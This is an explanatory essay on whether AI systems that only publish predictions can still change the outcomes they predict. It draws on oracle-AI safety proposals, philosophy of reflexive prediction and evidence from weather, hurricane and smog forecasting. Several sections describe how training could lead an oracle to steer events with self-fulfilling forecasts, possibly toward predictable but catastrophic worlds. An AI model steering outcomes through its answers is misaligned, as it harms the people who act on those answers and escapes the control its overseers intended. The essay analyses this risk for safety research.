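# Can a model that only predicts still change the facts it predicts?

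## What does it mean to say that a model only predicts?

A prediction-only system is an AI system whose only output is predictions or answers to questions. It cannot act in other ways, such as moving money or running a laboratory, and people decide what to do with its answers. Researchers also call such a system an oracle. *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on the AI discussion forum LessWrong, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Some researchers want to build powerful AI in this form because it seems unable to do the damage that a system acting on its own could do. Critics answer that a published prediction changes what people do, and can thereby change what it predicts.

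Suppose a forecaster with a long record of being right announces that a certain bank will fail within the month. The bank is in reasonable health, but each depositor who reads the announcement has a reason to withdraw their money before the others do, whatever they think of the bank's accounts. A bank lends out most of what it takes in and cannot repay everybody at once, so when the depositors withdraw their money, it fails. The forecaster only made a prediction, and the prediction was correct, but without the announcement the bank might still be open. The same thing would happen if the forecaster were a computer model.

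### Where the proposal came from

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, which worked on the dangers of advanced AI. One of his complaints was that the institute had neglected the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". Both calculate which action would do best on some measure, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out the action, whereas a tool displays the calculation for a person to consider. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one, and has no reason to trick the driver. Karnofsky distinguished tools, which he said have no wants, from the oracles he had seen others discuss, which he understood as systems with their own drives that people hope to contain.

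The standard early treatment of oracles is *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), which defines an Oracle AI as one that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". The paper examines various methods of controlling an Oracle AI and finds that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges.

The most developed current version of a model that only predicts is the "Scientist AI" of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that dangerous agency requires all three of intelligence, means of acting, and goals. Their design keeps the intelligence, limits the means of acting to computing the probabilities of answers, and aims to remove the goals. In a follow-up paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio,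 Richardson and colleagues (2026) distinguish honestly predicting what agents will do from making predictions in order to influence outcomes. They call a predictor "disinterested" if it has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about, and they try to achieve this through training.

These proposals rely on different things for safety. Karnofsky relied on the system having no drive behind the answers it displays. Bengio and his collaborators do not take this for granted, and much of their work gives reasons to expect that training will not produce a hidden goal. None of these researchers assumes that answers have no effects, since people would have little reason to build such a system if nobody was going to use its answers.

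### Influence, steering and the reaction function

The *target* of a prediction is the fact or quantity it is about, such as whether the bank fails or how much rain falls tomorrow. A prediction has *influence* when publishing it changes the target, as happened with the bank forecast. Machine learning researchers use the term *performative prediction* for prediction that changes the outcomes it is tested on.

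*Steering* is narrower than influence. It occurs when training, or the way people use a system, selects a prediction because of the effect of publishing it. For example, two forecasters might issue the same warning that a bank will collapse. The first has read the bank's accounts and honestly, perhaps mistakenly, expects a collapse. The second issues the warning because it will cause the collapse and so improve the forecaster's record. Depositors react the same way and the bank fails in both cases, so the two forecasters have the same influence, but only the second is steering, because only the second chose the warning for its effect.

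A model can steer events through its forecasts without planning to, and without its developers wanting it to. Suppose a company runs several versions of a forecasting program in public for a year and keeps the version whose forecasts came true most often. If one version happens to issue forecasts that bring themselves about, it has an advantage, so the company will tend to keep it. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues listed this kind of choice, between saved versions of a model based on errors measured after release, among the forms of feedback that their training must exclude.

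A *reaction function* f describes how a prediction influences the event it predicts. If p is the published probability of the event, f(p) is its true probability once people have seen p. The function is flat when the true probability is the same whatever number is published, as with a forecast of a lunar eclipse. Otherwise, the true probability changes with the published one. For the bank, the function slopes upward, because a higher published chance of failure leads more depositors to withdraw their money. It can also slope downward, as when a forecast of heavy traffic persuades drivers to stay at home.

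Heitzig's (2026) version of the function, in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, includes an entry for the case in which the oracle declines to answer. A function that is flat in his sense gives the same result for every number the oracle might publish and for no answer at all. Without that entry, one could miss a case in which publishing any forecast alarms people, whatever the number.

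The same idea applies to quantities. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, simulated a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When investors and customers saw a prediction, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. If a company would have earned 6 with no published prediction, a published prediction of 6 raises its profit to 7.8, and a published prediction of zero lowers it to 4.2. Each extra unit of predicted profit adds 0.6 of a unit to actual profit, so the slope is 0.6. Armstrong and O'Rourke chose these numbers for a demonstration, so they don't measure how strongly real investors react.

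### The objection, step by step

The objection to prediction-only systems is spread across several works. The version below is a reconstruction, and none of them contains it in quite this form.

1. People read the system's predictions.
2. Readers act on them.
3. Those acts change the target. So the system influences what it predicts.
4. Training or use selects the system's outputs by a measure that depends on what happens after publication.
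5. Some outputs do better on that measure because of the effect they have. So the system steers.
6. Nothing in that measure tracks human good. So limiting a system to prediction does not make it safe.

The first three premises have wide support, including from people who favour oracles. Armstrong and O'Rourke pointed out that even if the box works perfectly, the AI inside can still affect the world through its answers. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues raised the same point against their own design, because users rely on its answers when deciding how to act. Their example was an AI whose predictions about an election influence the result.

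The step from influence to steering depends on premises 4 and 5, which are more open to dispute. Rubi and Johannes, writing on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, defend them by arguing that an oracle evaluated on the accuracy of its predictions has an incentive to use its answers to make the world more predictable. Their example is a highly trusted oracle that predicts the stock market. People buy when it predicts a rise and sell when it predicts a fall, so prices move as predicted in both cases. The facts that existed before the oracle answered therefore do not determine which prediction it should give. If one of the two futures is easier to predict in detail, a measure of accuracy could favour that one.

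Whether premise 4 is true of a system depends on how its developers built it. It is not obviously true of a model that learns only from past records and that nobody later adjusts based on how its published forecasts turned out. Rubi and Johannes mainly considered this sort of model. They worried that the historical data contain no cases in which the oracle's own prediction affected the outcome, so it is unclear how the model will behave when such cases arise. That is a reason to be uncertain about steering, but a weaker one than a direct reward for steering would be.

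Karnofsky's defence of tools also concerns this step in the argument. He expected people to use what a tool displays, so he did not dispute the first two premises, but he denied that anything picks the display for its effect on the person looking at it. Heitzig argues more explicitly that influence is an oracle's purpose rather than a fault, because people consult it wanting its answer to influence them. He worries about how an answer is chosen when several would each come true once announced, because a capable system could learn to exploit whatever rule is used to choose.

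Someone who accepts the argument through premise 5 could try to reject premise 6 by having the oracle give whichever accurate prediction is better for humanity. Rubi and Johannes noted that somebody would then have to specify what is better for humanity, which is the problem people turned to oracles to avoid. But choosing predictions for accuracy alone could lead to very bad outcomes because, as they observed, life is fairly chaotic, and the most predictable worlds may be ones in which all humans are dead.

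The conclusion is only that confining a system to prediction is not enough to make it safe. Such a system might still be safer than an agent, or safe for some further reason. The argument also does not cover harm that involves no steering. For example, an honest but mistaken warning can ruin a sound bank even if the warning was not selected for its effect.

### The reply from weather and climate

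People who hear the objection for the first time often offer weather and climate models as counterexamples, which predict without doing anything to the world. When a weather service publishes a 70% chance of rain, some people take umbrellas, but that doesn't change whether it rains. Similarly, calculating how much the planet would warm for a given quantity of emissions doesn't make it warmer.

According to this reply, people read these predictions and act on them, but their acts don't change the target, so premise 3 is false. In other words, the reaction function for weather and climate is flat. Premise 3 is a good one to challenge because steering depends on influence. If publication makes no difference to the target, no prediction can score better on that target by changing it, so premise 5 fails too. A developer who could be sure that the reaction function was flat would know that the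 model cannot steer that target, without having to settle what goes on inside the model.

Whether the function is in fact flat is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between tomorrow's rain and the temperature at the end of the century. One flat case refutes the claim that all predictions influence their targets, but the objection requires only that the function slope for some of the targets people will ask about. The Scientist AI, as its designers described it in 2025, would estimate the probability of an answer to *any* question, whether about rainfall or bank failures.

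It may be more promising to apply the reply more narrowly and restrict prediction-only systems to targets like the weather, supposing the weather qualifies. Armstrong and O'Rourke gave similar advice for oracles whose answers people will read. Good questions are those whose answers do not depend on whether people know them. The worst are those where the oracle can make an unlikely possibility likely just by naming it, because it is then "not so much describing the outcome, but determining it". Following this advice would rule out many of the questions people most want answered, because they concern what other people will do.

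### How well AI systems forecast today

This matters more now that AI forecasts are no longer poor, because people are more likely to act on them. ForecastBench, a project of the Forecasting Research Institute, scores people and AI systems on their predictions of real events. Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) reports that the best specialised AI forecasters had reached 68.8 on the ForecastBench index by the autumn. The typical "superforecaster", the psychologist Philip Tetlock's term for someone with an unusually good record of prediction, scores 68.9. Ordinary human forecasts average 62.8, and general-purpose language models with no special tuning score just over 61.

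On this scale, a forecaster who answered every question with complete certainty and was always right would score 100, and one who gave every event an even chance would score 50. Harford explains that a forecaster could score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to some events that all happened and a 31.1% chance to others that didn't. The best forecasters, human or AI, therefore do much better than guessing but fall far short of certainty. The comparison between humans and AI is also indirect, because the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems have been answering different ones. ForecastBench adjusts for the difficulty of the questions, but by its own account the adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

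Even with that allowance, these systems forecast roughly as well as the best humans, so people have a reason to consult them and act on what they read, as the first two premises require. Harford's examples of what people now ask AI forecasters include interest rate decisions and whether Ukraine will hold a presidential election before a ceasefire with Russia. The central bankers, voters and governments who decide such things can read the forecasts too.

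## Is it the model that changes the facts, or the people who read it?

Another way to reject premise 3 is to argue that the depositors, not the model, brought down the bank. The model only displayed a number on a screen. The depositors read it, queued up and took their money out, and any of them could have stayed at home.

This reply runs together three questions: whether the prediction was a cause of the failure, whether making a prediction is an action, and who is responsible. Suppose a railway prints a timetable that lists the last train at 10.40, but the train leaves at 10.20 and forty people miss it. The misprint caused them to miss the train, because they would have come earlier if the printed time had been right. But the timetable did not do anything, and nobody would hold it responsible. The passengers would complain to the railway, which could hardly defend itself by saying that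 they had decided for themselves when to leave home.

Premise 3 needs only the causal claim, which can be true even if the system making the prediction is no more an agent than a timetable is. Philosophers disagree about whether AI systems act in any fuller sense. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, notes that some deny them any agency of their own while others attribute it to them freely, and takes a cautious position. The objection can be assessed without settling that disagreement. Karnofsky may well have been right that a tool has no wants, and that matters for whether it steers, but its forecast can still cause a bank to fail.

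### Merton's bank and Popper's oracle

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" and made the bank run its standard example. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes an invented bank in 1932 that is sound and could turn a large part of its assets into cash. One Wednesday, its president notices a queue of local factory workers, who aren't usually paid until Saturday. A rumour has spread that the bank is insolvent. The president knows the rumour will make the bank insolvent if enough depositors believe it, and by the end of Thursday the bank is insolvent.

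Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as an initially "false definition of the situation" that leads people to behave in a new way, which then makes it true. The prophet can then cite the outcome as proof of having been right all along. Merton's main concern was racial discrimination in the United States. White trade unionists kept black workers out of their unions, arguing that black workers were strikebreakers. Thousands of black workers, shut out of the unions and many jobs, then took work from employers whose staff were on strike. Merton observed that black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from industries where unions had since admitted black workers. This is the closest the essay comes to a test, but it is a loose one because those industries may have differed in other ways.

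Because the prophecy has to start out false, this definition leaves out an accurate warning about a shaky bank that hastens its collapse. It also fits probabilities awkwardly, since a 60% chance of failure is not plainly false before the run or plainly true after it. Merton mentioned self-defeating predictions, which he called "suicidal" prophecies, in a footnote and set them aside. The sociologist Michael Biggs narrows the category further in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), requiring that at least some of the people involved fail to see how their own belief helped produce the outcome. A depositor who joins a bank run because they understand exactly what it is does not meet that condition.

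The philosopher Karl Popper described a broader "Oedipus effect" in *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as a book in 1957. In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) defined it as the influence of a theory, expectation or prediction on the event that it predicts or describes. In the Greek story, an oracle foretells that Oedipus will kill his father, so his parents abandon him as a baby. He grows up without knowing them and later kills a stranger who is his father. Popper pointed out that the prediction started the chain of causes that led to the killing.

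Popper's definition doesn't require the prediction to be false at first, or to be announced. He gave it in a footnote about psychoanalysis, where he asked how far an analyst's expectations, including unconscious ones, influence a patient's responses. The definition also covers self-defeating predictions, although the name comes from a self-fulfilling one. Oliveira (1999), in *Popper e o “Efeito Édipo”*, quotes a self-defeating example from Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism*. If everybody knew that certain shares would rise for three days and then fall, they would all sell on the third day, and the price would drop too early for the prediction to be right.

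Merton thought this effect was "peculiar to human affairs", since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit. Popper too believed for a time that the effect might separate the social sciences from the natural ones. He later changed his mind, partly because of his 1950 argument about a "predictor", a calculating machine that obeys classical physics. He argued that such a machine could never completely predict its own future states or those of the surroundings with which it strongly interacts. Oliveira was unpersuaded, arguing that such predictors are abstractions and that the only real things resembling them are human beings. That was a fair description in the 1990s, but it is harder to maintain now that computers publish forecasts about as good as those of the best human forecasters.

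### Does anybody have to believe the prediction?

In 1956 the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum offered a counterexample to Merton's claim about human affairs, which Harel quotes. A computer predicts that a missile will miss its target if it stays on its present course. The missile receives this prediction as new instructions, changes course and hits the target, so the prediction has made itself false without a human reader. Grünbaum suggested that a forecast of a wheat surplus is no different in principle when it leads farmers to change their planting plans.

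Roger Buck disagreed in a 1963 paper, *Reflexive Predictions*. ("Reflexive" was the philosophers' word for predictions that affect their own truth.) In his version of the wheat example, an economist foresees an oversupply and a sharp fall in price. The growers believe this and switch so much land to other uses that the oversupply never comes, and the price may even rise. Buck thought that the growers act on a belief, whereas the missile merely obeys an order. As Harel sets them out, he had four conditions for a reflexive prediction:

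1. It would have differed in truth or falsity if its publication status had been different, for example if it had stayed private.
2. Its actual publication status was necessary for the people involved to hold the beliefs that moved them.
3. People believed it and acted on it, or would have done so if they had heard it.
4. Something about its publication, or the consequences, was abnormal or at least unexpected.

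These conditions cover the wheat growers but exclude the missile and any other machine. The fourth also excludes influence that everybody takes for granted. If a central bank publishes a low inflation forecast to restrain price rises, and does so in the usual way, the forecast has changed inflation but is not reflexive in Buck's sense.

Grünbaum answered that he had meant the missile as an objection to Merton's account, not Buck's, and Buck concluded that they had been politely "talking past each other". Harel agrees, because Buck's definition requires human participants and so settles the matter in advance. Buck still had a point about the missile. A computer that sends steering instructions is doing more than predicting, and a prediction-only system would not be allowed to send any. But if the computer sends only the forecast "you will miss by 200 metres to the left", and the missile's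 own program works out the correction, the output is purely a prediction and still changes where the missile lands. Whether a number works as information or as a command can depend entirely on what receives it.

George Romanos dropped the requirement of belief in 1973. Under his definition, a prediction is reflexive if the way someone words and distributes it helps make it true or false. This covers the missile. It also covers the effects of wording, such as a run that starts when people read that a bank has a 10% chance of failing, but not when they read that it has a 90% chance of surviving. In 1976 Mary Vetterling kept distribution in the definition but left out wording.

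Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, gave a weaker definition, under which a prediction is reflexive if publishing it changes the probability of the event. If a forecast raises a bank's chance of failing from 20% to 60% and the bank survives, the forecast is still reflexive under Kopec's definition, but not under one based only on the final outcome. Of the definitions, Kopec's is the closest to the reaction function. Kopec also argued that philosophers had understood reflexive predictions too narrowly, and so had been too quick to treat the problems as minor or easy to avoid.

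Harel thinks that the definitions that don't require belief are too broad. In one example, a scholar predicts how many articles will appear in a certain kind of unreviewed journal and publishes the prediction in one of those journals. The total would otherwise have fallen one short, so the scholar's own article makes the prediction true, even if nobody reads it. Harel therefore requires that people believe the prediction and that their belief explains what they do. Because scientists cannot observe what would have happened without publication, he compares a theory's predictions in one period with its predictions of the same quantity in a later period, when people had come to believe them and react to them.

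That is a sensible way to look for reactions in historical data, but the broader definitions are more useful for the objection to prediction-only systems. The journal example is trivial, but the prediction did change the number it was about. A safety argument that covered only people who believe the forecasts would miss cases where software reads them.

Harel shows that Merton drew the boundary in the wrong place. In another of his examples, a physicist predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth, and an engineer who believes the prediction invents a technology that prevents the collision. The prediction is self-defeating even though it comes from physics and concerns an inanimate object. Predictions don't change the path of Halley's comet because nobody who reads them has both a reason and the means to move it.

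### Four test cases

If a forecast is kept secret and nobody acts on it, it has no influence, and Merton, Kopec and Harel would all exclude it. Buck's definition can include it. Suppose that the economist hides the wheat forecast, the growers plant as usual because they haven't seen it, and the oversupply arrives. Publishing the forecast would have made it false, and hiding it kept the growers' ordinary beliefs in place, so Buck's first three conditions hold. The fourth may hold too if newspapers normally publish such forecasts. Popper's definition is a reminder to consider the economist too, since someone who has read the forecast and quietly sells a wheat farm may affect the market without publishing it.

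The definitions differ more clearly when only a thermostat receives the forecast. Suppose a model predicts that a room will fall to 12 degrees overnight, and the thermostat responds by switching on the boiler, so the room stays at 18. Thermostats, as ordinarily understood, have no beliefs, so Buck and Harel would not count the prediction as reflexive, but Romanos, Kopec and Popper would. The prediction influences the temperature, since the room would have been colder without it. Harel holds that humans are, as far as anyone knows, the only agents that react to beliefs today, but allows that advanced AI could do so. Premise 3 doesn't depend on whether Harel is right about this.

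In the next case, a notorious crank announces that a bank will fail. Every depositor thinks the announcement is nonsense but worries that some of the others will believe it. Each puts the chance of failure at one in ten, and since a withdrawal takes only an afternoon, they all withdraw their money. The bank fails, although none of them believed it would. This case falls outside Buck's third condition and Harel's definition, and it doesn't fit Merton's account of a rumour that works once enough depositors believe it. The definitions based only on the effect of publication do cover it. The depositors withdrew because the forecast was public and each of them knew it was.

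Finally, people may know that a forecaster exists without ever seeing a forecast. For example, a tax office might announce that its software predicts who will cheat, but keep the predictions secret and never use them, and taxpayers might become more honest. (Experimenters have also hidden an AI's prediction from the people it concerns, in a version of the puzzle called Newcomb's problem.) The announcement would have changed the facts, and taxpayers would have behaved the same way whatever the secret predictions were. This case doesn't fit any of the definitions of a reflexive prediction well. It is closer to what Harel calls reactivity in data collection, where people change their behaviour because somebody is observing or measuring them. It isn't influence in the sense that premise 3 needs, and it gives no hidden prediction an advantage over another. But keeping forecasts secret won't always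 leave people's behaviour unchanged.

### Are predictions a kind of instruction?

The philosopher Carissa Véliz (2026) comes close to reversing Buck's distinction between orders and beliefs. In *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, she argues that most predictions "contain veiled orders". Her example is a technology executive who says that his product will be the most important in history. He is selling it, and people who believe him will buy it and help make his prediction come true. She calls believing predictions uncritically "obeying in advance".

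Véliz is surely right about many sales pitches, but the wheat growers are a problem for her argument as a general account. They uncritically believed a forecast of oversupply, and their response prevented it. Oedipus's parents tried to prevent what the oracle foretold, and their efforts helped bring it about. So whether a prediction comes true doesn't depend simply on whether people accept or resist it. How readers respond to a forecast depends on what they want, which the forecast doesn't determine.

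Véliz could answer that the veiled order need not match the prediction. She suggests that an executive who predicts catastrophe may be trying to frighten people into giving him more power, rather than ordering a catastrophe. This explains why somebody might make such a prediction, but people who obey it by handing over power don't cause the catastrophe by doing so. Her account also works best when the forecaster has something to gain, whereas the bank's depositors would withdraw their money after an honest forecast as readily as after a self-interested one.

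Véliz holds that only human beings, not algorithms, are moral agents. Someone who accepts this can still accept premise 3. Her view implies that when a forecast ruins a bank, the people to question are those who built the system, published its output or acted on it, and there may be good reason to question all of them.

### Readers can refuse

The reply is right that readers are not part of a machine. Véliz wants them to ask who is making a prediction, what evidence supports it and who benefits if people believe it. Readers who ask these questions will ignore many forecasts, and a forecast that everyone ignores has no effect through its readers. In this respect, a prediction-only system differs from one that can move the money itself.

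Asking about a forecaster's evidence and motives protects people well against a crank or a salesman. But a system with a long and excellent record and nothing to sell would pass most of these checks, so they offer the least protection against the forecasts that people have most reason to trust.

People can also react to a forecast by resisting it. Harel imagines wheat growers who want a higher official price and set out to discredit the government economist responsible for it. They grow less than the economist predicted, at some cost to themselves, and cause a shortage. The prediction has still changed the harvest, even though the growers defied it.

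One careful reader cannot do much alone either. The crank's forecast brought down a bank without convincing anybody, although Véliz writes that predictions become self-fulfilling only if people believe them and act accordingly. A depositor who has checked the accounts and found them sound still has to wonder what the other depositors will do. Merton thought that the circle breaks only when people question the original assumption, and he doubted that telling them the truth would be enough to make them question it. Deposit insurance instead gives insured depositors little reason to run even if they believe the bank will fail, so the forecast loses most of its effect on them. Depositors with more money in the bank than the insurance covers still have a reason to run.

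## Do weather forecasts leave the weather alone?

People who read that it will rain tomorrow can change their plans, but that doesn't affect whether it rains. This reply to the objection is stronger than it first looks, because few predictions have more readers than weather forecasts or do more to change people's plans. The US National Weather Service issues about 1.5 million forecasts a year. Crosier (2026), in *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow’s High Temperature*, notes that airlines, food processors and electricity companies make costly decisions using next-day temperature forecasts. One extra degree Fahrenheit on a hot day can raise a city's demand for power by hundreds of megawatts. So the objection's first two premises, that people read predictions and act on them, hold for weather forecasts as well as for any other prediction. Yet the forecasts don't change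 the weather, so wide readership and trust are not enough to let a prediction change what it predicts.

Weather involves too much water and energy for people to alter it by changing their plans in response to a forecast. A centimetre of rain over a city of 100 square kilometres weighs a million tonnes, and the vapour gives off about as much heat in condensing as a one-gigawatt power station produces in electricity in a month. Forecasts have also become more accurate while people relied on them. *Fatal Errors* (Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine, 2023) found that the typical error in the National Weather Service's day-ahead temperature forecasts fell from about 1.37°C to 1.08°C between 2005 and 2017. This improvement doesn't settle whether forecasts affect the weather, because a forecast that brought about the weather it predicted would also be accurate.

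A few people who read forecasts can change the weather slightly. Cloud-seeding crews use forecasts to choose suitable clouds, then release particles such as silver iodide into them to encourage rain or snow. This works only on clouds that are already close to producing rain or snow, and the gain is modest at best. Air conditioners blow heat into the street, so if a forecast of a hot day leads people to switch them on, it must warm the city very slightly. The reaction function for tomorrow's weather therefore has some slope, but too little to matter compared with ordinary forecast error.

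### How a forecast is made

A conventional forecast starts from measurements of the air from satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations. A computer divides the atmosphere into boxes and gives each one a temperature, pressure, humidity and wind. It uses the equations of physics to calculate what these will be a few minutes later, and repeats the calculation until it reaches the forecast day.

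Forecasters then combine the output of models with their own judgement. *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts* (Molina and Rudik, 2024) describes how the US National Hurricane Center does this every six hours while a storm is active, using leading American and European models to predict the storm's path and maximum wind speed. To show how wrong the forecast might be, the Center adds its forecasting errors from the previous five years to it in 1,000 different combinations, which gives 1,000 possible storms.

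AI weather models learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to lead to the next, without using the equations of physics. McGovern, Tissot and Bostrom (2024), in *Developing trustworthy AI for weather and climate*, pointed out that global AI models still needed conventional models for training, though not for prediction. At that time, weather agencies and companies had put few AI methods into operational use. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running a global AI model operationally in February 2025, alongside its physics model, and the US weather agency NOAA followed that December.

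The argument that forecasts don't change the weather applies equally whether they come from equations or a neural network. Both kinds of model output numbers about the air, and switching to a neural network gives the people who read them no more ability to change the weather.

### Doesn't everything affect the weather?

People who read a forecast may change the weather by acting on it, because the atmosphere is chaotic and tiny differences in its state grow until they affect the whole pattern. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz made this idea famous by asking whether a butterfly flapping its wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. A driver who stays at home because of a forecast disturbs the air differently from one who sets out, and the difference is much larger than the effect of a butterfly's wings. Several weeks later, it may be raining somewhere that would otherwise have been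 dry.

This is true, so publishing a forecast probably does change the weather eventually, but nobody can foresee in which direction. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain in Leeds on a day six weeks away. Some readers change their plans, which changes the air over Leeds on that day and may cause rain or prevent it. As far as anyone can tell beforehand, the chance of rain is still 30%, and it would have been 30% if the forecaster had published 60% or nothing at all. The reaction function describes this probability, so it stays flat even though the weather on the day may change.

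A disturbance of this kind can't be used to steer the weather. No process can reliably select a forecast for its effect on the rain in Leeds unless that effect is at least slightly predictable from the forecast. A company that kept whichever version of its model had the best record might happen to keep one whose forecasts had disturbed the air in a way that made them more accurate. That advantage would not carry over to the following year, because the same forecast would have a different effect on a different atmosphere.

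To foresee and exploit the effects of its forecasts on the weather, a far more capable predictor would need to know the state of the air more precisely than any existing instruments can measure it, and also what millions of people would do after reading each possible forecast. Over a day or two, one can roughly foresee the effect of readers' actions on the weather, but that effect is tiny and so of little use. Nobody can foresee it by the time it has grown large, because the atmosphere is chaotic.

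### Changing the target from heat to deaths

The reply is much weaker when the question is about the weather's effects on people. Meteorologists distinguish a hazard, such as wind, rain or heat, from its impact, such as deaths, damage or demand for electricity. Although readers can't change a heatwave, they can change its impact by deciding whether to spend the afternoon outdoors.

To measure how much these decisions matter, Shrader and colleagues combined records of every death in the continental United States from April 2005 to July 2017 with the official day-ahead temperature forecast for each county. They compared days that were equally hot or cold but had different forecasts. On the hottest days, when the forecast average over day and night was above 30°C, each degree by which the forecast was too cool added 0.073 deaths per 100,000 people over that day and the next five. This is about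 3% of the normal daily death rate. Forecasts that were too hot had no clear effect. In freezing weather the pattern reversed, and each degree by which the forecast was too warm added 0.013 deaths per 100,000.

People died when a forecast led them to expect milder weather than they got. Shrader and colleagues estimated that halving forecast errors would save about 2,200 lives a year in the United States. Accounting for official heat warnings hardly changed the result, so the warnings explained little of the effect. Most of it seems to come from ordinary forecasts, such as those on the morning news.

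The study also found that, on very hot days with the same actual temperature, a forecast one degree higher was associated with about 40 minutes less leisure and 28 minutes more work around the home. Household electricity use rose by 0.14%, perhaps because people stayed in and ran the air conditioning.

The comparison depends on forecasting errors being close to random after accounting for the place, the season and the actual weather. If some unmeasured feature of the weather both misled forecasters and killed people, those deaths would be wrongly attributed to the forecasts. Shrader and colleagues checked humidity, wind and air pollution, and the results barely changed. The evidence that forecasts affect deaths is good, but the estimate for the hottest days is imprecise. When Shrader and colleagues fitted a simpler curve to the data, they could no longer show clearly that errors raised deaths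 on those days overall.

Shrader and colleagues also assume that forecasts don't change the weather when they measure how much forecasts change the number of deaths. They treat two days with the same temperature as comparable whatever the forecast was, which makes sense only if the forecast did not alter the temperature. They say in a footnote that forecast accuracy "does not affect realized weather".

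### Hurricanes

Hurricane forecasts show the same division on a larger scale. Molina and Rudik studied all 31 hurricanes that made landfall in the continental United States between 2005 and 2022, county by county. They rebuilt the official forecasts for one to three days ahead and compared them with the actual winds.

Counties with a forecast of hurricane-force winds received $36 million more in federal money for emergency protection than counties with a forecast of weaker winds, or over $300 more per person. The money pays for measures including evacuations, temporary flood barriers and generators for hospitals. Before Hurricane Irma in 2017, Miami-Dade County was eligible for over $13 million, which covered more than 9,500 hours of police overtime.

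When a forecast underestimated wind speed by 10 metres per second, damage in the county was $220 million higher than it would have been with a perfect forecast, and the federal government spent an additional $20 million on recovery. Molina and Rudik held the actual wind and rainfall fixed, so this is not simply because stronger storms are harder to forecast. Errors that large are rare, at nearly four times the usual spread across the counties in the study. Some forecasts for Hurricane Katrina in 2005 were severe underestimates because the storm strengthened more than expected just before it reached land.

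The spending estimate is less certain than the damage estimate. Federal records do not show when money was requested or spent, so some spending counted as protection, such as search and rescue, may have come after the storm, in response to the wind rather than the forecast. Molina and Rudik ran further checks for this. Their damage estimate has the advantage that it does not depend on observing how people prepared, since most preparation never appears in federal records.

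They also estimated that improvements in forecasting since 2007 have cut the total cost of hurricanes by 19%, or about $2 billion per storm, without weakening the winds.

In both studies, people read forecasts of a hazard, not of the deaths or damage it would cause. The studies therefore don't measure the slope of the reaction function for a published forecast of deaths or damage. They do establish that deaths and damage depend on what people have read, which is enough to make premise 3 plausible for a system that predicts deaths and damage. An alarming forecast of deaths would probably be self-defeating, since its readers would try hard to protect themselves.

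Warnings from an AI system in Texas don't change the water temperatures it predicts, but they can change how many sea turtles die from the cold. When the shallow coastal waters there cool suddenly, turtles become too sluggish to swim, and most die unless somebody rescues them. McGovern and colleagues describe a small neural network that has predicted these events since the late 2000s. Its first warning, in January 2010, came 48 hours ahead, and later ones have come up to 120 hours ahead. In response, barge operators stop travelling through the water and volunteers prepare to collect the turtles. None of this warms the water, so the temperature forecast doesn't affect its own accuracy. A forecast of turtle deaths, however, could prove too high because volunteers act on the warning and rescue turtles.

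### How to score a warning that worked

A forecast that a hurricane will kill 200 people in a town may persuade everybody to leave, so that nobody dies. Anyone who judged forecasters only by comparing predicted deaths with actual deaths would penalise them for their most successful warnings.

Meteorologists mostly avoid this difficulty by scoring their forecasts on the hazard rather than the harm it causes. The National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as correct if a tornado occurs in the right area at the right time, even if every resident has taken shelter. The National Hurricane Center reports its errors in forecasting a storm's position and wind speed. NOAA set up a programme in 2007 to improve hurricane forecasts, aiming to halve the average error in each of these within ten years. An evacuation doesn't affect a storm's position or wind speed, so a forecast that prompts one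 can save lives without becoming less accurate.

Checking how accurately a hazard was forecast doesn't show whether the warning helped. That depends on what would have happened without the warning, which can't be observed in a single storm. The two studies dealt with this problem by comparing many places that had similar weather but different forecast errors. This method works for a long series of forecasts, but it can't establish how many people a particular warning saved.

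Weather forecasting is a useful precedent for prediction-only systems because what a system is scored on partly determines whether its influence could improve its score. Frightening or reassuring people wouldn't improve a model's score for predicting wind speed. If its developers scored it on how accurately it forecast damage, readers' reactions to the forecast would affect the score.

### Smog and fire

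People can change some of the conditions in the air that forecasters predict. Ozone smog forms when sunlight acts on pollution, much of it from traffic. In the San Francisco Bay Area, a programme called Spare the Air asks people to drive less on days when forecasters expect too much ozone. If people do drive less, they prevent some of the ozone that was forecast.

People respond only slightly to smog alerts, so the reaction function slopes gently downward. Cutter and Neidell (2009), in *Voluntary Information Programs and Environmental Regulation*, compared days when the forecast was just above the threshold for issuing an alert with days when it was just below. The alerts reduced daily traffic by 2.5 to 3.5%. They had no statistically clear effect on total daily use of public transport, though there were signs of a rise at commuting times. The effect on smog is likely to be smaller than the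 effect on traffic, because traffic is only one source of the pollution and ozone does not fall in proportion to it.

Smog alerts may protect people's lungs more by keeping people indoors than by reducing the smog. Shrader and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which information about air pollution helped people avoid it. Avoiding smog changes its effect on people without changing the smog itself.

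The reaction to a forecast can be much stronger when there is a risk of fire. Electricity companies in California sometimes switch off power lines when forecasters expect strong, dry winds, so that a broken line cannot start a fire. This does not affect the winds, so it does not make the wind forecast wrong. But a forecast of how many fires the power lines will start is likely to be too high if the companies act on it. They can never be sure which fires they prevented, although a tree found lying across a switched-off line suggests that they prevented one there.

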